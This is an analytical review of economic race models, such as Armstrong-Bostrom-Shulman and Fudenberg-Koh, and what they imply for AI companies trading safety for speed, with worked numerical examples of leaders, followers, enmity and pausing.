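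Aghion and colleagues find that the incentive to escape competition almost always outweighs the discouraging effect, so fiercer competition speeds up growth. In 2005, Aghion, Bloom, Blundell, Griffith and Howitt instead described an inverted U, in which moderate competition encourages innovation but very fierce competition reduces it by leaving more industries with a discouraged follower.

According to Aghion, Harris and Howitt (2001), a little imitation almost always raises growth because it brings firms level more often, but too much lowers growth. In AI, distillation and published research may therefore indirectly make companies hurry by keeping them close to each other.

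### When a follower prefers the long shot

A company chooses both how hard to work and which methods to use. One method may be dependable, while another usually produces poor results but occasionally very good ones.

Take a leader with a score of 100 and a single round left to play. The company with the higher final score gets the whole prize. Careful work adds 10 points. Rushed work adds 24 points with probability 0.25 and 4 points otherwise, which is 9 on average, so it is the worse method by that measure. A careful leader finishes on 110, and the follower's chances depend on where it starts:

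| Follower's current score | Chance of winning by careful work | Chance of winning by rushing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 25% |
| 97 | 0% | 25% |
| 90 | 0% | 25% |
| 80 | 0% | 0% |

The follower on 90 finishes on 100 if it works carefully, and certainly loses. If it rushes, it has a one-in-four chance of finishing on 114 and winning. The follower on 80 gains nothing by rushing, because even with luck it reaches only 104 and still loses. The follower on 100 is level with the leader, and rushing would halve its chance of winning.

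The follower therefore gambles here when it is behind by no more than 14 points. The change between 100 and 97 is so abrupt only because careful work involves no luck in this example. If it involved a little, a follower slightly behind would still have a decent chance by being careful.

The table also assumes that the leader is careful, but it might rush too. Against a rushing follower on 90, a careful leader loses 25 per cent of the time. If the leader also rushes, and the two companies' luck is independent, it loses only when it fails and the follower succeeds, which happens 19 per cent of the time. This lower chance of losing gives the leader a reason to gamble when the follower does.

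When the follower is on 97, the leader does best by choosing the same method as the follower, and the follower does best by choosing the other one. In equilibrium, the leader is careful 69 per cent of the time and the follower rushes 92 per cent of the time. A leader more than 14 points ahead is certain to win by being careful.

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, gives sufficient conditions for the leader to choose the safe technology and the follower the risky one. This formalises the idea from sport that the side behind has nothing to lose. In Anderson and Cabral (2007), *Go for broke or play it safe?*, players can change how variable their progress is but not its average. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. In the 2004 version, Anderson and Cabral also give a condition for both players to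 take risks when neither is too far ahead, and add that a dominant player then emerges quickly.

Unlike the follower on 80, their players keep gambling even when they are far behind, partly because they have more than one round. If the example above had two rounds and the leader stayed careful, the follower on 80 could get lucky twice and reach 128, beating the leader's 120. The chance is only about 6 per cent, but it is worth taking if staying in the race is free.

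In Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), players pay to stay in the race and can quit. Each player can progress at a steady rate or choose a risky method with a different average return. In the basic version, only the player currently ahead can win the prize. The follower uses the risky method for as long as it stays in, however low the average return, and quits once the gap passes a critical size.

A follower that played safe would be paying to stay in a race it could not win, because the leader could play safe too and the gap would never close. A larger prize widens the critical gap, while a worse risky method narrows it. Without the risky method, a follower with even a tiny disadvantage quits, as in the 1983 patent-race model.

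In Liu's model, the leader never takes the risky method if its average return is lower than the safe method's. If its average return is much higher, both players always take it. In between, the leader takes it only when its lead is so large that the follower is close to quitting, because one lucky result could then end the contest, while an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead. Liu proves that these equilibria are unique within a broad class, but others could exist outside it.

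### Taking a different path

A follower can also try to pass the leader by taking a different research path. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, each player has a fixed research budget and chooses between two paths. Players succeed or fail together if they choose the same path, and independently if they don't.

Suppose the better path succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the worse path 40 per cent. If both players take the better path, the gap cannot change, because they succeed or fail together. If only the follower takes the worse path, it gains a step with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent and loses one with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent. It falls further behind on average but has some chance of catching up.

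In Cabral's model, the leader prefers to imitate the follower because it has more to lose from a smaller lead than to gain from a larger one. In equilibrium, both players choose randomly between two paths, but the follower chooses the worse one more often, so the gap tends to grow. This holds only if the paths are almost equally promising and the leader is far enough ahead, or under further assumptions about how patient the players are. If one path is much better, both players take it.

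Distillation ties a follower's progress to the leader's, so it is the opposite of gambling on a method the leader has ignored. It may suit a fast follower, but a company that badly wants to be first has more reason to gamble.

### When second place also pays

Most of these gambles make sense because the loser gets nothing. Suppose that, in the scoring example, first place is worth 100 and second place is worth 40. With only two companies, the follower on 90 gets 40 even if it loses. Rushing is still worthwhile, but the expected gain from it falls from 25 to 15.

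Adding a third company can reverse the follower's choice. If the third company is certain to finish on 95, the follower can work carefully, finish on 100 and collect 40 for second place. If the follower rushes, it has a one-in-four chance of winning the first prize of 100, but otherwise finishes third on 94 and gets nothing, so its expected prize is only 25. The follower should therefore work carefully as long as second place is worth more than 25.

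If earnings rise in proportion to the score, with no bonus for rank, only the average score matters. Careful work adds an average of 10 points and rushing adds 9, so care is better however far behind the follower is.

Liu extends his model to include a prize for the loser and a small chance that the follower succeeds from behind. The follower still gambles for as long as the race is one it might quit, since there is no third player to take second place from it. The second prize mainly affects how long it stays. Let B be the total prize money, c each player's monthly cost, and λ_L and λ_F the monthly chances that the leader and the follower succeed. Nearly equal prizes keep both players in indefinitely if

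(λ_L + λ_F) · B / 2 > c

With total prizes of 100 and monthly chances of 8 and 2 per cent, this means a cost of less than 5 a month. If the cost is higher, moving money from the first prize to the second makes the follower quit sooner, because it reduces the reward for overtaking.

### How well these models fit AI

AI companies release a model, sell it and start on the next one, so losing one round seldom ends the race. The lead changes often, which weakens the case for quitting after falling slightly behind. Companies far behind have carried on too. Mistral still releases models, although no single release seems likely to put it first.

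Revenue for lower places is one likely explanation. Fudenberg and Koh build this into their model by giving each firm a continuous profit of

exp(αA_i − βA_j)

where A_i is the firm's own capability, A_j is its competitor's, and α is larger than β. If α is 0.1, an extra unit of capability raises a firm's profit by about 10.5 per cent, whether it is ahead or behind. Such a follower has a reason to improve even if it will never lead. Investors' money and other businesses can also keep a company going, so the survival of so many followers doesn't prove that second place pays well.

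Spillovers, the benefits that competitors get from one company's research, make it cheaper to stay in the race but less attractive to go first. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two firms for which innovating and imitating cost different amounts. The firms either race to enter first or each wait for the other to enter, and waiting is more likely when demand is very uncertain. Not all AI companies have waited, so the expected gains from leading must often seem large enough to outweigh the savings from copying.

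Nearly all these models have only two players, while AI has several companies near the top. Cabral compares research to sailing, where the leader in a two-boat race can protect its lead by copying the other boat's moves. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated, and he suspects the same is true of research. An AI leader can hardly copy every competitor's approach at once. Its competitors also have to worry about the companies behind them, so a failed gamble would hurt them more than in a two-player race.

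How a company behaves depends largely on what it thinks it is racing for. A company that expects to sell models for years alongside several competitors has good reason to protect its customers and market position. But a company may believe that the first to automate AI research will gain a permanent lead through the feedback loop described earlier. It would then treat each release as one stage of a winner-takes-all race. A follower moderately far behind the leader would then have a strong reason to gamble, even if its belief were wrong.

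It is less obvious what a follower would gamble on. The rushed work in the example offers a small chance of a large gain, whereas skipping a safety test almost certainly saves a little time but carries a small chance of serious harm. Saving a little time doesn't help much when a company is several months behind. It would do better to bet on an unproven training method, which it could still test properly.

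## Theory of the trade-off between speed and safety

Some models of innovation races, many of them written with AI in mind, let competitors trade safety for speed directly. In the simplest ones, each developer chooses one safety level for the whole race. The follower matters a great deal in these models, largely because it affects how the leader behaves.

### A race with one safety decision

Much of the later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report that the journal AI & Society published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which it cannot change, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is

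score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is that team's safety level, and otherwise works safely. The other teams never finish, so their safety levels don't directly affect the risk.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much worse a competitor's victory is for a team than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a competitor's success is as bad for it as a disaster. An AI company that expects second place to be very profitable would have a low e, while one that expects the winner to take the whole market would have a high e.

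### How the follower sets the leader's safety level

Suppose there are two teams and both capabilities are public. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − lead, where the lead is the difference between their capabilities. It would go only just below, because anything lower adds risk for no benefit. Winning this way is worth about s − lead to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore undercuts the leader if

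s − lead > (1 − e) × s

which simplifies to s > lead / e. The leader keeps the follower from undercutting it by choosing

s = lead / e

or 1 if lead / e is more than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the winner's safety level.

If the leader has a capability of 1.0, the follower has 0.8 and enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.2. The leader's safety level is then 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and the probability of a disaster is 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win.

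Both teams would be better off if the leader took full precautions and the follower let it win. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But once the leader had committed to full safety, the follower could get almost 0.8 by taking fewer precautions to win, so the leader has no reason to trust the follower's promise to hold back.

The disaster risk rises quickly as the lead shrinks or enmity grows:

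| Lead | Risk at e = 0.25 | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The leader wins in every case, so any disaster comes from the leader's system. But the leader would have taken full precautions if the follower had not been close behind. Judging responsibility only by which company had the accident would therefore miss the pressure the follower created.

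The follower cuts its own safety level too. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), whose model includes this one as a limiting case, finds that the follower chooses (1 − e) times the leader's level. In the example that is 0.2, which gives both teams a score of 0.6, so the leader would fall behind if it were more careful. The follower is less safe than the leader whenever e is above zero, as people who worry about followers would expect, but it does harm by making the leader lower its safety level.

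A follower therefore makes the race more dangerous by catching up and less dangerous by falling back. While capabilities are public, a late entrant in third place adds no risk, however careless it is, because only the gap between the top two teams counts. It starts to affect the risk when it overtakes the second team.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. A leader could therefore be more careful if its closest competitor had a stake in the leader's success. SpaceX has such a stake in Anthropic, which rents chips from it.

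### Sharing the prize

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add such a promise to the race. Winning becomes less valuable compared with losing, since the winner keeps less and every company gets some satisfaction from the donations. If companies pledge a share t of the prize and value a donated dollar at v times a dollar they keep, the race proceeds as if enmity had fallen to

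e × (1 − t) / (1 − t + t × v)

With the same lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, and with v = 0.6, the results are as follows:

| Share pledged | Leader's safety level | Leader's expected payoff | Follower's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 72% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

The leader gives away nearly three quarters of the prize but is still better off, because without the pledge a disaster would have been likely. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. An exception is a leader whose lead already allows full safety, since it expects a payoff of 1 without the pledge and can only lose by signing.

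Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect only if every competitor signs, to keep companies from relying on others to make the pledge. Making the winner pay is harder, because a company with a very powerful AI might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. If its competitors expect that, the pledge no longer reduces the pressure on them.

### What competitors know about each other

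The formula above assumes that each team knows how capable the others are. Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. They argue that AI researchers in 2013 were close to the last case, because the researchers knew what resources they had but not which approach would work.

In all three cases a team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race and skipping precautions adds little. For two teams, the safety levels are μ / (2e) if nobody knows anything, c / (1 + e) if each team knows only its own capability, and lead / e for the winner if everything is public, with a maximum of 1 each time. Averaging over the possible capabilities gives these disaster risks:

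| | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak. A weak team wins only if the others are weak too, which is uncommon when μ is large. When capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong, and that happens more often than a weak team winning. Teams that know nothing about themselves can't tell whether taking a risk would help, so they are the most careful.

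Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and describe the competitors as states developing a dangerous military technology such as a powerful AI system. If k₁ and k₂ are the two scores, the probability that the first state wins is

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures decisiveness, or how much a lead improves a state's odds of winning. A state ahead by 0.1 wins 55 per cent of the time if m = 2, and more than 99 per cent of the time if m = 50. When m is low, giving up safety hardly improves a state's odds, so both states are careful. The risk usually rises with m.

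Luck also changes the effect of information. States compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut safety sharply if they discover that they are close. The cut in safety outweighs the reduced competition only when a small advantage is likely to decide the race. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6.

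It is hard to say where AI companies fall on this scale. The lead changes often, which might mean luck matters a lot, but it would also change often if the companies were nearly equal in ability. Companies also only partly know how capable their rivals are, because they can't see each other's in-house models.

Secrecy may particularly reduce safety at a company that thinks it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when states know only their own capability, weaker states choose lower safety levels regardless of their competitor's actual capability. They cite the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States hurried to catch up. By their account, the Americans had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4 by 1961. The example fits the model only loosely, because building more missiles isn't the same as building them carelessly,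 but it does show that a leader can behave like a follower if it wrongly believes it is behind.

### Cheaper computing power

These models fix capability before the race begins, whereas in the equations of Jensen and colleagues described earlier, it depends on how much computing power a developer buys. The parameters α and β in those equations set how quickly safety and performance improve with the computing power spent on each, and θ sets how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

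Cheaper chips let a developer buy more for both purposes. If it doubles both amounts, the odds of a safe outcome change by a factor of

2^(α − θβ)

With α = β = 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster rise by about 19 per cent if θ = 0.5 and fall by about 29 per cent if θ = 2. For identical developers, cheaper computing power makes a disaster more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β, which equals 1 in this example.

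When one developer is better than the other at turning computing power into performance, the effect of the discount on safety depends on who gets it. If θ is fairly high, helping the stronger developer is safer because a wider gap relieves the pressure on the likely winner. This agrees with the result that a larger lead allows more safety. If θ is low and either company can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is safer. Both would otherwise have been willing to invest in safety, but widening the gap makes the weaker one cut back on safety to keep up.

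Here, a follower's own carelessness can be the main danger, depending on whose system can cause a disaster. If only the winner's system can cause one, Jensen and colleagues find that helping the stronger developer is better whenever θ is above −1, which covers nearly every realistic case.

They also find that helping a developer that fears disaster more than its competitor does can backfire, because the less fearful one cuts safety to stay competitive. A large enough discount avoids this problem by leaving the other developers almost no chance of winning. The favoured developer can then concentrate on safety, provided that greater performance brings it no reward beyond winning.

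American chip restrictions presumably widen the gap between American and Chinese developers in a similar way. But they do so by raising the follower's costs, so results about discounts don't carry over directly. The findings are also less certain than proofs because they come from numerical tests on selected values. No developer can enter or leave the model, so any weak company in it has been there from the start.

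### What one more company does

When the teams' capabilities are public, adding teams to the race raises the risk of disaster because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With μ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average gap from one third to one sixth and raises the risk from 67 to 83 per cent.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. The industry's total resources are fixed, so each company has less when more of them compete. The companies then put a larger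 share of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

The expected value of reaching AGI also depends on how many companies there are. It is positive for a company below a critical number and negative above it, yet the companies race even when it is negative. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda explaining that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part.

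A hypothetical example shows why a late entrant might join a dangerous race. Suppose four companies are already racing and the probability of a catastrophe is 60 per cent. A fifth company would raise it to 62 per cent and have a one-in-five chance of being first. Being first is worth 100 to the fifth company if there is no catastrophe, and it loses 100 if there is one, whoever causes it. If it stays out, it expects to lose 60. If it enters, it expects to lose 62 and gain 0.2 × 0.38 × 100 = 7.6, a net loss of 54.4. It therefore does better by entering, even though a company certain to be first would still expect to lose 24.

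Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer. It also improves safety when the number of companies is below the critical number, because they can use the extra money to become safer as well as faster, but it reduces safety above that number. UChicago Harris therefore describes limiting the number of companies and supporting those that remain as one possible combination of policies.

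The paper's abstract and the school's account report results that depend on how many companies there are and how much each has to spend. Neither specifies whether the companies are identical or gives a separate result for a company that is ahead or behind. The results support the claim that another entrant adds pressure on every company, but they give no reason to think that the newcomer will be more careless than existing companies.

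A late entrant may be more careful than the companies already in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve matters, partly because private companies respond by becoming more cautious. A private company that could convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach would have a similar effect. Whether a late entrant makes the race more dangerous therefore depends partly on how it divides its resources between speed and safety.

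*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, differs on the effect of the number of players. Its model assumes that every player ends up with a product and that the least restrained product determines the risk of a catastrophe. A player that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some of its chance of winning without reducing the risk. In equilibrium, all players therefore choose the same level of restraint, and the player that values winning most sets it.

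Polborn finds that two players are the worst case and that further players make everyone more careful, because a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. His equilibrium condition suggests that this depends on the size of the prize. The pressure to loosen restraint is proportional to

π × (N − 1) / (N × (N + π))

where N is the number of players and π is the value of winning to the keenest player, measured against a catastrophe that costs it 1. If π is 0.5, going from two players to five reduces the pressure from 0.10 to 0.07. If π is 10, the same change raises it from 0.42 to 0.53. More players start to make things worse once winning is worth more to the keenest player than avoiding a catastrophe.

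A late entrant whose survival depends on a single AI system may also value winning more than its established competitors do. In this theoretical model, they would all have to match its recklessness. This is a reason to worry about late entrants that are especially eager to win, but a leader could be just as eager.

### Safety work that customers pay for

All these arguments hold only if safety work puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the usual example of a company that delays a release for more testing and loses customers to a less cautious competitor. But some safety work makes the product better. A model that follows instructions reliably and doesn't leak private data is easier to sell, and few people would buy a fast self-driving car that kept crashing.

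The race above can accommodate this with one change. Suppose each unit of safety costs κ points of score instead of 1. A follower then has to cut more safety to make up the same gap, and the leader can choose

s = lead / (κ × e)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4 when κ = 1, 0.8 when κ = 0.5, and 1 when κ = 0.4. If safety improves the product enough to make up for the slowdown it causes, κ is zero or negative and even the follower takes full precautions.

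How much this helps depends on the type of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should encourage considerable spending on safety for many types of accident, and that such spending is hard to separate from improving the product. But it also argues that companies neglect the research needed to anticipate rare catastrophes. Customers can notice a model that gives wrong answers every day, but they have no practical way to compare two models' chances of causing a disaster that has never happened. As evidence, the paper cites a growing number of stories about leading firms rushing tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories are about leaders, so they don't show that followers are worse, though we would expect them if followers were putting pressure on leaders.

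The American think tank CNAS (2026) also finds that demand for safety and security differs between businesses, consumers, governments and companies' own internal use. Safety work may therefore be profitable for a follower that sells to banks but not for one that sells entertainment. When a company uses its best model in-house to speed up its research, it has no outside customer to satisfy.

The lead-over-enmity result therefore still holds for precautions that customers can't see or won't pay for, including much of the work to prevent catastrophes. Advice about which developer to help is less robust. Jensen and colleagues find that when either developer can cause a disaster, a low θ makes it safer to help the weaker one. A low θ can mean that safe systems also perform better.

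### Several sellers and repeated decisions

The race model also rests on the assumption that only the winner's AI matters. In practice, a follower also releases its AI, which can cause harm too. If both teams in the earlier example released their systems and the risks were independent, the probability that neither system caused a disaster would be 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, even if the teams' choices stayed the same.

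Teams would probably choose less safety if the loser's safety level also affected the outcome. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this case and find that the race becomes more dangerous the more the loser's level counts. A team that takes precautions still gives up some of its chance of winning, but now controls only part of the risk, because a careless follower adds to the danger even if it loses. With e = 1 and both safety levels counting equally, teams that don't know their capabilities choose half the safety level they would choose if only the winner's mattered, unless the maximum safety level of 1 limits their choice.

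Having several sellers can also weaken the motive for cutting safety, because the company in second place can still make money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models ordinary competition and allows safety-related costs to rise with use. A company with many users would then have more to lose from a careless release than a follower with few. A follower hoping to win the leader's users would still have to consider the higher costs it would face if it succeeded.

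A company with many users would then have more to lose from a careless release than a follower with few. A follower hoping to win the leader's users would still have to consider how much more it could lose if it won them.

Even a company with no competitors might hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into three parts, which come from discounting future gains, ignoring harm to others, and the contest itself. Falling behind most directly affects the contest part. If that part is small, a company that catches up will still have most of its incentive to hurry.

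Finally, real companies can revise their safety decisions during the race. In the one-decision race, the leader has to lower its safety level in advance because it can't respond once the follower has undercut it. But an AI company can often see a competitor's release coming and decide then whether to shorten its own tests. A leader that can respond quickly has less need to cut safety as a precaution, and the follower gains less from a cut that the leader can match. The result could be restraint or a series of matching cuts, depending on how the companies expect each other to react. Analyzing this requires a model in which companies choose their speed repeatedly, such as Fudenberg and Koh's.

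## Theory of waiting, catching up and pausing

A developer that can revise its decisions can hold a system back until it understands the risks, or slow down now and speed up later. Its position relative to rivals can also change while it waits. Models that include both possibilities can show whether a follower that catches up becomes more careful.

### Followers that gamble until they catch up

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that may deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks, which their competitors share. A follower that isn't very capable, or is only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. A very hostile follower that is closer to the leader in capability cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage. In that case, the shared risk falls if the follower catches up.

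A simplified example shows why. As in the race of Armstrong and colleagues, winning is worth 1 to the follower, the leader's victory is worth 1 − e, and a disaster is worth 0. If the follower waits, the leader wins safely. If it deploys now, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses to the leader. Deploying now is better if

e > d / (w + d)

With a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the follower gambles if its enmity is above 0.25. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is 5 per cent, it gambles only if its enmity is above 0.67.

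Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the follower catches up. It understands the technology better than before, so it can choose a careful version with a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 1 per cent chance of a disaster. A rushed version would have a 35 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster. The careful version is worth 0.645 to the follower and the rushed one 0.625, so it chooses the careful one. The follower is as hostile as before, but the risk from its system has fallen from 10 per cent to 1 per cent.

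In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, by contrast, a follower that catches up increases the danger, because the leader cuts back on safety in response. Whether catching up makes the follower itself more careful depends a lot on what it gains in the process. A state that catches up through years of its own research probably learns how the technology fails. An AI company that catches up through distillation or by buying more chips may gain capability without much of that knowledge, so there is less reason to expect it to become more careful.

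*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making the riskiest technologies safer can have little effect on overall risk, or even increase it, if competitors weren't using them before. In the example, if safety research halves the rushed version's risk to 5 per cent, that version becomes worth 0.65 and the state switches to it, which raises the risk from its system from 1 per cent to 5 per cent.

The example assumes the leader is safe. If the leader might cause a disaster, waiting is worth less, and a follower has more reason to try to win. A follower that distrusts the leader's safety work may therefore take risks it would otherwise avoid.

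The leader can also reward the follower for holding back. *The IAEA Solution* considers a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, but when technological leadership is very valuable, whether it is depends on the size of the gap between leader and follower.

### What takes the place of enmity between companies

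Companies don't usually regard each other as military threats, but they can still have high enmity. Bova and colleagues apply the concept to firms, for which a disaster could mean a complete ban on the technology. In money terms, a company's enmity is

e = (value if it wins − value if a competitor wins) / (value if it wins − value after a disaster)

Three invented companies show how much this can vary:

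| Company | Value if it wins | Value if a competitor wins | Value after a disaster | Enmity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company that must lead to survive | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New company that can live on second place | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Established company with other businesses | 400 | 340 | 150 | 0.24 |

With a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent chance of a disaster, both new companies would gamble, while the established one would narrowly prefer to wait. They would make these choices even if they did not dislike their competitors. The first new company gambles because losing the race would ruin it as surely as a disaster would.

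Convictions can also increase enmity. If a company's founders believe a competitor would use powerful AI recklessly, they may see its victory as close to a disaster. They could then convince themselves that taking risks to beat it serves safety.

### A leader that pauses and a follower that doesn't

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change their speed at any time. Each firm's capability grows at a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research or how well institutions have prepared, rises at a constant speed g below 1. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means keeping the frontier at the safety threshold.

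There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ, which may increase with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this hazard immediately, because systems already above the threshold stay dangerous until safety catches up.

Development costs nothing. As before, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its competitor's at rate β.

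In the pacing equilibrium, the follower always races. It earns more by improving, and it adds no danger while it is behind, because the danger depends only on the frontier. If it slowed down, the leader would also have to wait longer for it to catch up, and might decide not to wait.

The leader, on the other hand, controls the whole risk. It can race to a chosen distance above the threshold and then pause until either safety or the follower catches up. If it is exactly on the threshold, it can pace instead. Either way its lead shrinks, but once the firms are level they can both hold back.

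When two firms are level, their behavior depends on where they are relative to the threshold. They race below it, pace at it, and pause a little above it. They race again if they are far above it, because they would lose too much growth by waiting and the danger would continue in the meantime.

### How dangerous racing has to be

With a constant hazard we can compare the two outcomes directly. Suppose both firms start on the threshold, their current profit is 1, and they discount future profits at rate r. If both pace, each firm's expected profits are worth

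1 / (r − g(α − β))

and if both race, they are worth

1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is at least as good for both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The model does not specify a unit of time. Suppose one unit is a year, g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.05. The cutoff is then 0.025 a year. Profits grow by about 5 per cent a year with racing and about 2.5 per cent with pacing, so a hazard of 2.5 per cent a year cancels the benefit of racing.

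That hazard adds up to a 22 per cent chance of disaster over ten years. At any lower risk, both firms would prefer racing, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about society's losses.

A higher cutoff applies to a firm that slows down while its competitor keeps racing. If both firms slow down, each loses some of its own progress but also suffers less from the other's. A leader that slows down alone gets no such relief, so it does this only if the hazard is above

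(1 − g)α

If α is 0.1, this is 0.05 a year. Below the lower cutoff, Fudenberg and Koh find that permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is impossible in the equilibria they study, where firms respond only to the current state of the race. Between the cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Above the higher one, pacing remains an equilibrium and racing doesn't. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs:

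| Speed of safety progress (g) | Lower cutoff | Higher cutoff | Equilibrium at a hazard of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.075 | Racing |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.05 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.75 | 0.0125 | 0.025 | Pacing |

Between the cutoffs, the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader knows that the follower will keep racing after drawing level. Pacing until then would earn the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, slightly less than the 0.3448 from racing immediately, so it races. A late entrant that seems determined to race whatever happens can therefore make the leader race too, even while the entrant is still behind.

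If the hazard is 0.04 a year, r is 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, two equally advanced firms above the threshold would pause for up to about 3.2 years to let safety catch up. They would race if the wait were any longer. A leader on the threshold would let the follower draw level if its lead were no more than about 5.5 years of full-speed development, but would have too much to lose if its lead were larger.

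### Hidden progress

Pacing is harder to maintain when firms can't see each other's unreleased systems. Fudenberg and Koh consider two evenly matched firms that each promise to pace as long as the other does, and to race forever if they catch the other racing. If a firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, it can build a lead of (1 − g)L before the other notices.

Pacing fails however short the lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive any lag if the hazard is above the higher one. Between the cutoffs, the longest lag that pacing can survive rises steeply with the hazard. With the numbers from the previous example, it is about six and a half months at a hazard of 0.026 a year, 2.9 years at 0.03 and 11 years at 0.04.

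These times would be much shorter in a faster-moving industry. If the hazard, the discount rate and both profit rates were ten times as high, the six and a half months would shrink to about 20 days. AI companies often keep models in-house for longer than that, so secrecy could easily break an agreement between them when the danger is barely high enough to justify pacing.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator follow a company's internal work, which would shorten the lag. This would help a follower that wants to know whether the leader has really slowed down, and it would be equally useful to a leader watching a competitor that has almost caught up.

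### Danger from models behind the frontier

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can race harmlessly only because the hazard depends entirely on the most capable system. That assumption is plausible if the danger is losing control of a system more capable than any that people have handled before. It is much less plausible for misuse, which Choi and colleagues list as a separate category of risk that includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. An attacker can use a less capable model, as long as it is good enough for the attack and complies with harmful requests.

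Suppose a leader releases a model in January that could help with a serious attack, but its safeguards reliably prevent this. In May, a follower releases an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Attackers get their chance in May, although judging by the frontier alone would date the danger to January. The leader could have paused in January without delaying the attackers. Open-weight models, whose safeguards users can often remove, lag the frontier by roughly four months on average.

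The assumption is partly defensible. The safety threshold includes how well institutions have prepared, and four months may be enough to fix the weaknesses that the leader's model exposed. A follower's model would then arrive in a better-protected world. But the theoretical model applies the same threshold to both firms, whereas real safeguards differ between companies.

We could instead give each firm its own threshold. Suppose the leader has a capability of 10 and safeguards good enough for 10, while the follower has a capability of 8 and safeguards good enough for only 6. The follower is then 2 units above its threshold and creates all the danger, despite being behind. The leader can't remove this risk by pausing, so the follower itself would have to slow down.

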